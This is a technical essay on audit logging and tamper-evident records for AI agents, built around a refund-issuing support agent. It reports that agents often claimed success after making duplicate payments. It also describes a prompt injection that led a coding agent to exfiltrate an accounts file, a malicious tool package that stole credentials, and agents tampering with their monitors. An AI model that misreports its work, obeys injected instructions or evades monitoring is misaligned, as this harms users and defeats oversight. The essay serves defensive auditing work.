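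The pattern suits actions that begin with a database change, so it does not suit shell commands. *Cordon* (2026) extends the idea to an agent's whole task. It holds back all the task's external effects, checks them together against the agent's authority and the data they came from, and then releases them. Fowler mentions a simpler version, in which a program stores outgoing messages until they are due. The shop could hold refunds for an hour to give employees time to cancel mistakes, but the agent would not yet have a payment reference number to put in its email.

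Holding effects back is most useful when they cannot be reversed. *Atomix* (2026) gives the example of a travel booking with a refundable flight hold, a hotel reservation with a cancellation fee and a confirmation email. Only the email cannot be undone, so it should go last. Atomix is a prototype, and its developers do not claim that it guarantees exactly one effect after a crash. They tested its crash-safe duplicate detection only with unit tests, which check small pieces of code in isolation.

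### Why a replay must not send the refund again

After a crash, the harness has to rebuild its state and then finish any interrupted work. During the rebuild, Fowler's gateway has to block outgoing calls, because the idempotency key alone is not enough to prevent repeats. If the accountant replayed the November run in February, the payment service might have deleted the key by then, in which case it would pay again.

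When the harness reaches the end of the log, it can reopen the gateway and resolve any intents that have no recorded outcome. The same problem occurs in durable execution systems such as Temporal. If an activity finishes but its result never reaches the event history, recovery runs the activity again, so a payment activity needs an idempotency key that survives the restart.

Reprocessing old events with corrected code is also difficult when the original code has already made a wrong payment. Suppose a bug made the shop pay a customer $40 where the fixed code computes $14. Fowler writes that the gateway then needs to track the difference between what happened and what should have happened. Here it should report a $26 overpayment and must not send the customer another $14.

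Many agent frameworks recover by restoring a saved checkpoint and calling the model again. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) points out that the model may then write a slightly different request. If the model also generates the idempotency key, the new request can carry a new key, and the service will treat it as a separate payment. The harness should therefore read the key from the stored intent.

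### Repeated actions in agent software

Users have reported repeated actions in much of the software used to build agents. Zheng and colleagues collected at least 45 reported issues from 12 frameworks and found that none of the frameworks enforces exactly one execution per tool call. In LangGraph, tools ran again when a paused run resumed, and a maintainer confirmed the problem and called it hard to fix. CrewAI users reported emails going out twice, and users of the automation tool n8n reported repeated charges. In Claude Code, a tool ran again after a person had approved it, and the shop's refund would be waiting for the same kind of approval. A few of the issues concern other faults, such as an undo function that reversed the work of unrelated agents. We can't tell from the collection how often these faults happen, because nobody counted the runs that went well.

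Li's controlled study does measure rates, using nine models and 25,930 test runs on simulated services with deliberately introduced faults. When the service had acted but its reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. When the original request was still in transit, they repeated it in 56%. When the network delivered one request twice, the action happened twice in 74% of runs, and the agents received no error.

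Changing the services helped much more than changing the harness. Three production harnesses and a bare loop produced duplicates at similar rates, between 26% and 30%. When Li let every write accept a key, agents used one in 98% of runs and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents retried a delayed request with its original key in 432 cases, and none produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when agents sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key on the retry.

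Agents sometimes did worse when they could check whether a write had succeeded. They duplicated about 30% of the unprotected writes they could look up, but only 13% of those they could not. When they could not check, the strongest models usually asked the human operator, who always knew the answer in this simulation but might not in practice.

Automatic retries did the most harm to both the record and the result. Many programs use a library that resends failed requests without reporting the retries to the calling code. In Li's tests, these retries cut the share of runs with exactly one action from 72% to 50%. A harness that logs only its own calls to such a library would record one refund request even if the payment service received two. Stripe's libraries attach keys to their automatic retries, but Stripe tells developers to store a key themselves if retries have to survive a restart.

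The agent's report is poor evidence that nothing went wrong. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed at the end. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers. The payment to the first coworker, Alex, went through but returned an error. In one run, the agent checked its payments, found the $200 and moved on. In another, it paid Alex again, which emptied the account, and then charged the last payment to the user's card. Both runs met all eleven of the task's requirements, so checking only those requirements would have missed the extra $200.

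Nobody can erase a duplicate action, only compensate for it, so Li counts duplicates even if the agent later reversed them. Compensation requires knowing which side effects came from which records. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) recommends linking every side effect to the records that justified it, so that someone who finds a bad record can list the effects to correct. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any way to roll back.

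### When the harness cannot write to the log

Logging can also fail while the agent keeps running, perhaps because a disk is full or a network connection has dropped. The harness must then either stop or act without a record.

Vault, a HashiCorp program that stores passwords and encryption keys, stops processing requests when it can't log them. HashiCorp's *Audit devices* explains that ignoring audit failures would open "an avenue for attack". For example, an intruder who could fill the disk could then work unrecorded. However, stopping means that a full log disk can take down everything that depends on Vault. According to *Recover blocked audit devices*, Vault also won't process a request to add another log at that point, so HashiCorp recommends setting up redundant logs in advance. Vault can also block when a single entry exceeds the system log's size limit. Agent developers should test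 for this, since a model's full input can be far larger than an ordinary log entry.

US government standards leave room for judgement. The basic NIST control, reproduced in csf.tools' *AU-5*, requires an alert to staff when logging fails and lets each organisation choose what else to do. A stricter version, in myctrl.tools' *AU-5(4) Shutdown On Failure*, calls for a full or partial shutdown or a reduced mode of operation, unless another means of logging exists. NIST's low and moderate baselines include only the basic control. One defence requirement listed in ATO Pathways' *Shutdown System When Auditing Failures Occur* has application servers shut down by default when logging fails "unless availability is an overriding concern". Another has login services queue their records locally until the connection returns.

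If the shop's agent stopped completely when it couldn't write to the log, customers would wait, and anyone able to fill the log disk could shut down the support desk. If it carried on, the log would have a gap when an attacker would most want one. A better rule for the shop would depend on the action. The agent could keep looking up orders and drafting replies while a local queue held the entries, but refunds and emails would wait until the log could accept an intent. A hospital might also stop lookups, because one of the main things its auditors check is who read a patient's record.

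An event-sourced agent won't pay without a record of its intent if the payment step waits for the store to accept that record. With logging added afterwards, a developer has to add this check, because logging libraries usually let a program continue after a failed write and some telemetry tools drop records under load. If the log fails after a payment has gone out, neither design can stop the payment. But if the intent is already on disk, the harness can hold the service's reply, refuse new refunds and record the outcome once the log works again.

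## What does logging added afterwards miss?

Anyone who wants an audit log for an existing agent usually has to attach one to software that already works without it.

Suppose the shop's support agent has issued refunds for a year, leaving only plain lines such as "refund issued order=1042 amount=40.00 status=ok". The shop wants better records but can't afford to rebuild the agent. It can add logging in the harness, in a gateway between the agent and its tools, through the tracing standard OpenTelemetry, or in the operating system. It can also collect records from the outside services the agent uses.

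### Wrappers and callbacks in the harness

A wrapper is a function that records a call and passes it on to the real function:

```
def refund_logged(order, amount):
    log("refund started", order, amount)
    result = refund(order, amount)
    log("refund finished", order, result)
    return result
```

Many agent frameworks also provide callbacks, which run a developer's code before or after each model call or tool call. Either method can log everything the harness handles, including the model's exact input, the proposed refund, Okafor's approval and the payment service's reply, and no other capture point has access to all four.

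Any code that calls `refund` instead of `refund_logged` leaves no log entry. Shell commands leave a larger gap. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSight* that a single shell command can bypass this kind of logging. The wrapper records the command, but not the actions of any programs the command starts.

Audit logging adds little run time. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) gives timings from a working product that prepares quarterly reports. Writing an audit entry to the database took a median of 6.34 milliseconds over 20 writes. The added checks and logging together took less than 0.2% of the run time, because model calls took nearly all of it.

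### A gateway in front of the tools

Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for listing and calling tools that other people have written. The programs that offer these tools are called MCP servers. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 20,000 third-party servers by mid-2026.

A gateway receives each call from the harness, logs it and forwards it to the right server. One gateway can cover every agent in a company. It is a separate program, so a fault in the harness cannot corrupt its entries. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) recommends logging every tool call with the caller's identity, and checking that identity when the connection opens instead of inside each tool.

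The gateway has no record of the model's input, and it can log only the calls a tool receives and the replies it returns. King and colleagues describe a tampered MCP package that reads a credentials file, copies it to a hidden file and sends it to an attacker, while still returning the answer the user wanted. The gateway would log a normal call and reply. Agents also have built-in tools, such as a shell, a file reader and a web fetcher, whose calls never reach an MCP gateway.

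In ten trials, *Cartograph* (2026) measured a delay of about 5 milliseconds, or 0.8%, from a gateway on the same machine. The percentage is low partly because each trial, with or without the gateway, included about 650 milliseconds for starting the server and connecting to it. If the server stayed running, the 5 milliseconds would be a larger share of a short call.

A gateway on another machine adds more delay. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* estimates a median of 62.4 milliseconds for a call through a remote proxy, compared with 30.4 for a direct call within the same region. Both figures combine a local measurement with modelled network delay. A shop would hardly notice the difference on a refund, since the agent spends far longer waiting for the language model.

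Saving a log entry to permanent storage can take longer than creating it. In *Governed MCP* (2026), creating a hash-chained record takes 0.73 microseconds, but each write to permanent storage takes about a millisecond. The prototype does not do this write for every decision, so its chain may not survive a restart.

### OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry is an open standard, with free software, for recording what programs do in a common format. A trace consists of spans, and each span records one operation's start time, end time and attributes. For agents, the standard defines spans for operations such as invoking an agent, calling a model and running a tool.

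The agent part of the standard is unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* is marked "Development", and the database company Greptime (2026) reported in May that nobody had announced a date for a stable version. A program that keeps logs for seven years may later need to translate today's attribute names.

The choice of required attributes matters more to an auditor. Programs have to report the conversation identifier and the agent's version only when these are available, and the system's instructions and the message history are opt-in. A program can therefore follow the standard and still be unable to show the accountant what the model read before it proposed $40.

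OpenTelemetry spans usually come from wrappers and callbacks in the harness, so a tool call that bypasses them produces no span.

### Capture in the operating system

Programs on a Linux machine have to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to start another program, open a file or use the network. A feature called eBPF lets an administrator run small programs inside the kernel whenever such an event occurs. The kernel checks each one before loading it to make sure it can't crash the machine or run forever.

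AgentSight combines kernel events with the agent's conversation. The conversation normally travels in encrypted form, so AgentSight attaches to the functions of the encryption library and copies the text before encryption or after decryption. It then matches the model's outputs to later events in three ways:

- It follows the family tree of processes that the agent starts.
- It looks for events shortly after a model response, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
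- It searches for text from the response, such as a file name or web address, in the arguments of later operations.

In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page led a coding agent to read a file of user accounts and send it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded the steps from the web page to the outgoing connection as 521 events, which it merged into 37.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues ran three tasks with Claude Code, each three times with AgentSight and three times without, and measured slowdowns of 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4%. The 3.4% slowdown added just over 4 seconds to a task of about 128 seconds, and the 4.9% slowdown added 1.1 seconds to a task of about 22.5 seconds. Three runs are too few to distinguish effects of that size from ordinary variation in how long a model takes to answer.

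*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks how an agent's influence spreads through files. It marks any file that a marked process writes to, and any process that later reads that file. In the test, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring script read it afterwards. The tracing platform Langfuse recorded the agent's own steps but did not link them to the later reader. Agent-Warden rebuilt the whole chain in all 30 runs of each set-up. Cui and colleagues designed the chain in advance, so the result shows that the rules work as intended but does not measure how often real agents leave such chains. Langfuse could also have made the link if every program had passed along a shared identifier.

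Agent-Warden's overhead was between 0.2% and 3.5% on a workload that started processes and handled files 1,000 times in a row. But it doesn't record prompts or network destinations, and it misses files that a program reads through shared memory instead of ordinary read operations. Its marks on files can also disappear when the machine restarts or runs short of memory. When a child process ends, its parent gets a mark even if the parent ignored the child's output, so some links are false.

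Another drawback is the volume of events. King and colleagues used strace, an older tracing tool, to record 4,047 agent sessions, some of them with attacks, and got about 3,500 system events per session on average. Detectors that worked from these events could tell attacks from normal sessions, and detectors that also had the tool lists and transcripts generally did better. Some types of attack were clear in one kind of evidence but barely visible in the other. The median harmless session looked much like the median malicious one in its system events, so an auditor shouldn't expect to understand a run from these events alone.

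For the refund, the kernel would show the harness connecting to the payment service's address, but not the order number or the amount, which would be inside the encrypted message.

### The services' own logs

The payment service's record is the best evidence that the money moved, because the shop's software didn't write it. It typically contains the amount, the time, the account and a reference number. It doesn't contain Okafor's approval, and it shows which agent run made the request only if the shop sent an identifier with it.

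Collecting these records puts no load on the agent, but getting them and matching them to the shop's own takes work. The service also decides what to keep and for how long, so Hugging Face was lucky to get logs from the outside sandbox in July.

| Where the logging attaches | What it shows of the $40 refund | What it misses | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper or callback in the harness | The model's input, the proposal, the approval and the reply | Calls that bypass the wrapper, and most effects of shell commands | 6.34 ms per database write, and under 0.2% of run time with the other added checks |
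| Gateway | The exact call, the caller and the reply | The model's input, built-in tools, and anything a tool does besides replying | About 5 ms on the same machine, and an estimated 32 ms for a remote one |
| OpenTelemetry | Spans for the model calls and tool calls | Whatever the code that produces the spans misses, and message text unless someone turns it on | Depends on how much the program exports |
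| Operating system | The processes involved and a connection to the payment service | The amount and approval, unless it also captures decrypted text, and any work on other machines | 0.4% to 4.9% for AgentSight, 0.2% to 3.5% for Agent-Warden |
| Payment service's log | That $40 left the account, and when | The approval, the reason and often the agent | No delay to the agent, but staff time to obtain and match records |

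### Paths around the log

A log added afterwards can miss a whole category of actions without any sign of it. *Persona-Execution Separation* describes a product with an approval step for tool calls. When the researchers tried to time that step while the agent followed a fixed procedure, they got no measurements, because only a different mode of the product sent tool calls through it. An audit log attached to the approval step would have recorded none of the tool calls made during fixed procedures.

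An empty log is easy to misread because it can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. The two also look identical on monitoring screens, according to a November 2026 post on OpenTelemetry's blog.

The shop can look for side paths by comparing two capture points. If the gateway logged 412 refunds in March and the payment service lists 415, three refunds took another route. That route could be an old script, an employee using the payment service's website, or a plug-in recently added to the agent. Each new tool can open another path, so the shop would have to repeat the comparison regularly. Logging can achieve complete mediation only if the shop also closes the other routes, for example by giving the payment key to the gateway alone.

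### Sampled, dropped and shortened records

Tracing systems often discard records on purpose. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK* describes sampling as a way to control noise and overhead by reducing the number of traces a program collects and sends. In an example from the monitoring company Datadog, sampling cuts the exported traces by about 98%, while the summary statistics still count all the traffic. The shop's dashboard could show the correct number of refunds even if the trace of a disputed refund had been discarded.

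The usual refinement, tail sampling, waits until a trace has finished and keeps it if it meets chosen criteria, such as containing an error or a slow request. This helps developers find faults, but a refund that somebody disputes three months later probably produced no error and took the normal time, so its trace would probably be discarded. Random sampling is worse if the approval and the payment are in separate traces. If the shop kept 2% of traces, chosen independently, it would keep both for only one refund in 2,500.

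Records also get lost on the way to storage. Programs often send their telemetry through OpenTelemetry's Collector, which forwards it. If the destination is unavailable, the Collector queues records, by default often up to 1,000 batches, and keeps trying for up to five minutes. OpenTelemetry's *Resiliency* explains that the Collector drops new records when the queue is full and old ones when the time runs out. If the shop's log server were down for ten minutes, the agent would keep issuing refunds, and the records from roughly the first five minutes would be lost.

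A crash can lose everything the Collector holds in memory. The monitoring company Dash0 sent 100 traces to a Collector that used the batch processor, restarted the Collector, and recovered none of them. In November 2026, OpenTelemetry announced that it was deprecating the batch processor. Operators can have the Collector save its queue to disk or put a durable message queue in front of it. Both reduce the losses, though a full disk or a long enough outage still causes some.

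Other records are incomplete. Claude Code can export its activity through OpenTelemetry, but the company has to turn this on. According to the search and security company Elastic, the export also leaves out prompts and tool arguments by default, and two further settings restore them. Even with those settings on, exported tool arguments are limited to 512 characters for each piece of text and about 4,000 for the whole input, according to Anthropic's documentation. If the agent sent a 900-character email, the record would lack the last 388 characters, which might include a promise to the customer. A company that needs the full text has to store it separately and put a reference to it in the record.

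### Missing identifiers and shared credentials

If the support agent hands email writing to a second agent that starts its own trace, the accountant has one trace that ends with a request for an email and another that begins with that request. On a busy day there may be hundreds of each. Matching them by time would work for most but fail for those that overlap.

The remedy is to pass the same identifiers from each program to the next. Honeycomb, another monitoring company, requires a conversation identifier on every span and a unique name for each agent, which is stricter than the OpenTelemetry standard. *SMCP* (2026), a proposal for a more secure version of MCP, includes identifiers for the task, the session and the chain of calls in each audit entry. These fields help only if every agent in the chain copies them, and an agent from another company might not. *From Agent Traces to Trust*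 lists records that span several agents as an unsolved problem.

AgentSight can link events without such identifiers by inferring the connections. Its time window is less useful when several agents work at once, since a file opened 200 milliseconds after one agent's model response may have been opened for another agent. If the agents all run inside one process, the process tree doesn't separate them either. An inferred link is useful to an investigator, but the log should mark it as an inference.

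Shared credentials cause the same problem in the services' logs, as OpenAI found with its package service. The shop could give each agent its own payment key, or have the gateway attach the run's identifier to each request. A separate key would show which agent acted, but not who approved the action.

### Overwritten prompts and the provider's copy

Even a complete list of actions can refer to things that no longer exist. The log might record that the agent ran with a prompt called `refund-instructions`. If an employee edited that prompt in December, the name now refers to different text, and the accountant could easily mistake the new instructions for the ones used in November. The log needs to record the prompt's version number or fingerprint, and the shop has to keep every version the log refers to.

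The model behind a name can also change, because a provider may point a general name at a newer model. The OpenTelemetry conventions therefore have separate attributes for the requested model and the model that produced the response, and the shop should record both.

A shop may not be able to get a missing prompt back from the model provider. Providers keep some API requests, for purposes such as detecting abuse, but only for a limited time that depends on the product and the contract. Some customers arrange for the provider to keep nothing. If the provider in the refund example kept requests for 30 days, it would have deleted the November 12 request by December 12, two months before the accountant asked. Terms also change, so the shop needs to know which ones applied on the day of the run. The provider's copy also covers only the model calls, so the shop would need records of the approval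 and the payment from elsewhere.

### Why earlier history is gone

Logging added afterwards records only what happens once it is installed. King and colleagues leave out agents that were already running when their sensor attached, because the sensor would have missed the start of the run. On October 30, 2026, OpenTelemetry released version 1.0.0 of a tool that uses eBPF to report on Linux programs that are already running, with no changes to their source code. It too can report only what a program does after the tool starts observing it.

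The shop can't work out the earlier events from its present data, because f, the function that turns events into a state, can produce the same state from different histories. In the seven-event version of the refund, the order's state was (40, paid, 40, yes) after both event 6 and event 7, so the state doesn't show whether the run had ended. Two refunds of $20 would give the same total as one of $40. An approved refund and an unapproved one look alike in a database that stores only the word "refunded".

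The shop can still gather whatever records other systems kept, including payment statements, the mail server's copies of sent messages, database backups and old versions of files in Git. It should enter these as imported evidence, with the source and import date, and mark the gaps as unknown. Otherwise, a later auditor could mistake imported entries for original ones and conclude that the logging had been running in November.

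### The emitter-based design

Ojewale and colleagues proposed one of the more complete designs for adding an audit log to a company's existing tools. Small pieces of code called emitters sit inside tools such as the training software, deployment system and model server. Each emitter sends events to one append-only store in a common format, with fixed identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. Auditors use these identifiers to put together a timeline.

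People enter some of the events by hand. A company might have approved a dataset in a meeting, or waived a safety test for two weeks, without any software recording it. Someone enters the person responsible, the reasons, the scope and any conditions in a command-line program, which writes the decision to the same log.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source Python library to show that this is feasible. It contains:

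- a callback for a widely used training tool from Hugging Face, which records the start and end of training, the settings and the test results;
- a function that registers datasets with their version and origin;
- a component for model servers that records each request's path, the time it took, and hashes of the request and the response;
- the command-line program for approvals, waivers and attestations;
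- a log file with a hash chain, and a function that checks the chain.

Attaching the training callback takes about two lines of code. Ojewale and colleagues describe the overhead as modest but report no measurements. They apply the design to two invented cases, the bank's mortgage chatbot and an assistant that drafts clinical notes, and they haven't tested it with auditors or in a working company. The study shows that the pieces can be built and connected easily, but not whether people would use them.

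The design is better suited to tracking a model's lifecycle than an agent's work on a task. The accountant could use it to find out which model and prompt version were live on November 12 and who had approved them. But if the shop ran its own model behind this server component, the log would hold a pair of entries for each of the four model calls in the refund, with hashes in place of the text. The refund call would be part of a hashed response, so the accountant could not read it in the log. The payment and Okafor's approval would appear only if a developer wrote additional emitters for them.

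The log also records an approval only if somebody remembers to enter it. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a stricter version of the format could require an approval event before any event that completes a deployment. An auditor who checks that rule afterwards will find the violation, but the deployment will already have gone ahead. If the deployment software reads the log and stops when the approval is missing, that step no longer has logging added afterwards, because the step depends on the log.

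### Solace Agent Mesh

Solace's Agent Mesh is a software platform in which agents exchange messages through an event broker (a program that delivers messages between other programs). Its audit logging came with the product, but the agents don't need it, which is the defining feature of logging added afterwards. According to Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance*, logging is on by default, and an operator can turn it off with one setting. The platform then keeps enforcing its access rules but records none of its decisions.

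Solace has nine types of audit event. Five cover logins, access decisions and tool calls, and four cover changes to who can use a shared resource. The record of a tool call includes the user, agent, tool, session, duration and any error. Solace leaves out tool arguments, prompts and model responses so that customer data doesn't spread into the logs. That is a reasonable choice for privacy, but the accountant would learn only that the support agent had used the refund tool successfully at 14:07, not the order number or the amount. None of the nine types records a person's approval of a particular call.

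The platform writes the tool event after the tool returns, which leaves it open to the dual-write problem. A crash during the payment would leave no record of a finished call. The access decision, which presumably comes just before the call, might show that the agent had tried to make it. But Agent Mesh logs permitted calls at the DEBUG level, which many companies switch off in daily use, and refusals at the more serious WARN level. Audit records share their threshold with ordinary operational messages, so a company that kept only INFO and above would log every refusal but no permissions.

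Each audit event has a sequence number, which starts at 1 in each process, and a random identifier for that process. A gap in the numbers can reveal a record lost mid-sequence but not records lost at the end, because nobody knows what the last number should have been.

Agent Mesh writes all of this as structured text to the program's standard log output, mixed with its other messages. It has no audit database and doesn't hash or seal the records. Operators have to send the records to a log service such as Splunk or Datadog, and decide there how long to keep them, who can read them and whether anyone can change them. A large company may prefer this, since it probably has one protected store for all its logs. But records are protected only once they reach that store, and until then anyone who controls the machine or the software that collects the logs can drop them. A small company that never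 sets up a log service has no lasting log.

### Where retrofitting is the better choice

Despite these gaps, adding logging afterwards is often the only option. A company that uses Claude Code can't rewrite it as an event-sourced program, but it can turn on the export and get a record of each prompt, model request, error and tool result. Anthropic's kit for building agents exports the same data because it runs the same program. The shop could wrap its refund function in an afternoon. Rebuilding the agent around a log might take months, and a mistake in the new payment step could do more harm than the missing records.

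Logging from outside the harness can also catch misleading entries in the harness's own log, as Dai and colleagues did with a second log. An event-sourced harness needs that check as much as any other, and its developers may also want kernel capture to see what shell commands do.

Outside capture is of little use if the agent can tamper with it. Cui and colleagues assume that nobody has taken over the kernel or the program that loads their sensor. King and colleagues ran their tracing tool in the same container as the agent, and they acknowledge that a malicious agent could try to interfere with it. An attempt would probably leave a trace in the log, but their detectors don't check for one. Customers also can't use kernel capture on products that run on the vendor's computers, so they get only what the vendor exports.

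### Moving to an event-sourced log in stages

The shop can move its refunds to an event-sourced design gradually, with the old agent working throughout.

The shop starts with identifiers because every later comparison depends on them. It adds the run, agent version, prompt version, parent call and approval to the records it already writes, and sends the run's identifier to the payment service in a field that the service will store. It keeps its own field names in the log and translates them when exporting, so that changes to OpenTelemetry's names don't affect old entries. An employee can then pick ten refunds at random and try to follow each one from the customer's message to the payment service's record. If a refund can't be followed all the way, the point where the records stop linking up shows which program isn't passing the identifiers on.

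Next, the shop puts a gateway in front of the payment service. The gateway gets a new payment key and writes an intent event before each refund and an outcome event after it. If it can't write the intent event to the log, it doesn't issue the refund. The shop then cancels the old key. Any unknown programs that still use the old key will stop working, which is disruptive but shows where the side paths were. The shop can find some of these programs beforehand by checking the payment service's records for recent uses of the old key.

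The log now needs a starting point for orders that already exist. Accountants handle this with an opening balance, and the shop can do the same by writing a baseline as the first event in each order's stream:

```
{"stream": "order-1042", "seq": 1, "type": "BaselineRecorded",
 "time": "2027-03-01T02:00:00Z", "actor": "migration-1",
 "data": {"price": "40.00", "refund": "paid", "total": "40.00",
          "told": "unknown", "approval": "not recorded",
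          "source": "orders database, 2027-03-01"}}
```

The function f gets one more rule, which sets the state to the baseline values. These values show what the database contained on March 1, which may be wrong, so the shop should first check the totals against the payment service's statement. The function must also distinguish "unknown" from "no". The old database never stored whether a customer had received an email, so if f treated "unknown" as "no", the agent might email a year's worth of customers about old refunds.

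Refunds that change during the export are another hazard. The shop can pause refunds for a few minutes at night, or write each order's baseline in the same transaction as its first new event. If a refund is halfway through, somebody has to settle it with the payment service before writing the baseline.

For the next few weeks, the old database continues to control refunds while the harness also writes events. Every night, a program applies f to the log and compares the result with the database, and both with the payment service's statement. The database comparison will find changes that produced no event, such as an employee correcting a refund on an administration screen. Finding payments missing from both the log and the database requires the statement. Some mismatches will come from crashes, because the shop now writes to two stores. Employees have to investigate each one before deciding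 it is harmless.

The length of this stage depends on the number of refunds. If n refunds pass with no mismatch, the shop can be about 95% confident that the true mismatch rate is below 3/n. After 3,000 clean refunds, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. This estimate covers only the kinds of refund that came up, so the shop should also test rare ones, including reversals, partial refunds and payments that time out.

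The shop then switches the payment step to read the order's state from the log and pay only if there is an approval event. The old refund table becomes a projection, and only the program that updates it keeps permission to write to it. Keeping the table up to date for a few weeks lets the shop go back to the old arrangement if something goes wrong. To test the change, the shop can leave the approval event out of a dummy order, which should keep the refund waiting, and run the deletion test on a copy of the data.

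The shop should also keep its old logs and backups, because the baseline for order 1042 holds only the order's state on March 1. The plain log line from November is still the only record the shop itself made of the $40 refund.

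## How can an outsider check that nothing was changed or left out?

The shop's new refund log is append-only in the sense that its software only adds events, but whoever runs the database can still change or delete them. Database permissions don't fully prevent this. Dai and colleagues, for example, kept a log outside the harness in a database table. The account that wrote to it could insert rows but not change or delete them, and a database rule blocked every update and deletion. The table's owner could still remove the rule or empty the table. Somebody at the shop has the same power over the refund log, and an accountant looking at it in February can't tell whether they have changed or deleted anything.

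### Chaining the events

To make changes detectable, the store can save a hash with each event. Hashing each event separately isn't enough, because someone who changed an event could replace its hash as well. In a hash chain, each hash also covers the one before it:

```
h_i = H(h_(i-1), i, e_i)
```

Here e_i is event number i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. The program must put each event into a standard form before hashing it, as with ESAA's task list.

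Take events 3, 4 and 5 from the seven-event version of the refund. Suppose that in December an employee changes the approver in event 4 from Okafor to Lind. The hashes below are invented, and shortened from 64 characters to four:

| i | Event | Hash stored in November | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | RefundProposed, 40.00 | 5d0a | 5d0a |
| 4 | RefundApproved, 40.00, Okafor changed to Lind | c7e2 | 19bf |
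| 5 | RefundPaid, 40.00, rf-5520 | 83f6 | 2e90 |

Anyone who recomputes the hashes finds a mismatch at event 4. If the employee replaces c7e2 with 19bf, the mismatch moves to event 5, because h_5 covers h_4. To hide the edit, the employee has to replace the hashes of event 4 and every event after it.

Someone who controls the database can easily change the log and rebuild its hash chain, because calculating the hashes needs no secret. *Agent Flight Recorder* took about 48 microseconds to record an event with a hash chain, so rebuilding a chain of a million events would take less than a minute. The rebuilt chain would pass every check.

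Cutting off the end of the log takes even less work. Without events 5 to 7, the log is still a valid chain, and it ends with an approved refund waiting for payment. Agent Flight Recorder tested its chain by editing or deleting events at ten positions in a 10,000-event log. The chain exposed the change at nine positions but not at the last event, which has no later hash to check it against.

The accountant therefore needs a copy of the latest hash that the shop can't alter. Suppose the shop emails the accountant a checkpoint every midnight with the number of events so far and the latest hash. If the checkpoint for November 12 gives 48,210 events and a hash beginning 7a3c, the log the shop produces in February must have that hash at event 48,210. Nobody knows a practical way to find different events that give the same SHA-256 hash, so a rebuilt or shortened chain would fail this check.

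A checkpoint protects only the events that came before it. If an employee deletes the record of an afternoon refund and rebuilds the chain before the midnight checkpoint, the checkpoint will match the altered log. More frequent checkpoints leave less time for this. At one event per second, a checkpoint every 1,000 events leaves about 17 minutes, and one every 100 events leaves 100 seconds.

### Signatures and changing keys

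The shop can also sign each hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder without the private key can't rebuild the chain. But the harness needs the key to sign, so an intruder who takes over its machine gets the key too.

Cryptographers worked on this problem in the 1990s. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit Bellare and Yee with first defining the property that a solution needs. Someone who breaks into the machine must be unable to alter, insert, delete or reorder earlier entries without detection. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describe a design with a logging machine that an attacker might capture and a trusted machine somewhere else:

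1. The two machines start with a shared secret key, A_0.
2. The logging machine adds each entry to a hash chain. It then uses its current key to compute a tag for the latest hash, which nobody without the key can forge.
3. It replaces the key with a hash of the key, A_(j+1) = H(A_j), and destroys the old one.
4. When the trusted machine receives the log, it recomputes the keys from A_0 and checks the tags.

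An intruder who breaks in at three o'clock finds only the key in use at that time. Because a hash can't be run backwards, the intruder can't recover the earlier keys, and so can't create valid tags for altered earlier entries.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that nothing can protect entries written after the takeover, because the intruder then controls what the machine writes. They also acknowledge that cryptography can reveal deletions but can't prevent them. Ma and Tsudik found that some deletions go undetected too. An intruder can cut off the most recent entries, which are the most likely to record the break-in, and the trusted machine can't detect this because it has no record of how many entries there should be. Their fix combines each new tag into a single running tag for the whole log and erases the separate ones, so the intruder can't take the last few entries back out of the running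 tag.

These designs assume that the logging machine is honest until someone breaks in. But the accountant may distrust the shop itself, which has run the machine since the first entry. If the shop secretly kept A_0, it could recompute every later key and write any history it liked.

### Merkle trees and witnesses

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, treat the party that keeps the log as untrusted from the start and rely on auditors who repeatedly challenge it to prove that old events are still there. With a plain hash chain, an auditor has to process every event between two checkpoints. Proving that one event belongs to a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes of data that way, compared with 3 kilobytes in their design.

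The design builds on the Merkle tree, in which a program hashes the events, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one is left, called the root. For the refund's seven events, the tree looks like this:

```
                   root
             /              \
        h(1-4)              h(5-7)
        /    \              /    \
   h(1-2)    h(3-4)    h(5-6)    h(7)
```

To prove that event 4 is in the log, the shop gives the accountant that event and three hashes: event 3's, h(1-2) and h(5-7). The accountant hashes event 4, combines it with event 3's hash to get h(3-4), then combines the result with h(1-2) and then h(5-7) to get the root. If this matches a root that the accountant received in November, event 4 was in the log then and hasn't changed. For a log of 80 million events, the proof needs about 27 hashes. The accountant sees only the events in dispute, not other customers' events.

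Crosby and Wallach add a second kind of proof, which shows that a newer version of the log still begins with all the events in an older version. An auditor who has the root hash from November can use this proof to check the one from February without rereading the log.

Neither proof exposes a shop that keeps two logs and shows one to its accountant and the other to its bank, because each log is internally consistent. In the Agent Flight Recorder tests, the chain and the tree detected none of these forks, but comparing the logs with published roots detected all of them. The people who receive roots have to compare them. In Crosby and Wallach's design, either clients pass every root to the auditors immediately, or the log's operator publishes each root where everybody can see it. They assume that at least one auditor is honest, and they warn that tampering with an event that nobody audits will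 go undiscovered.

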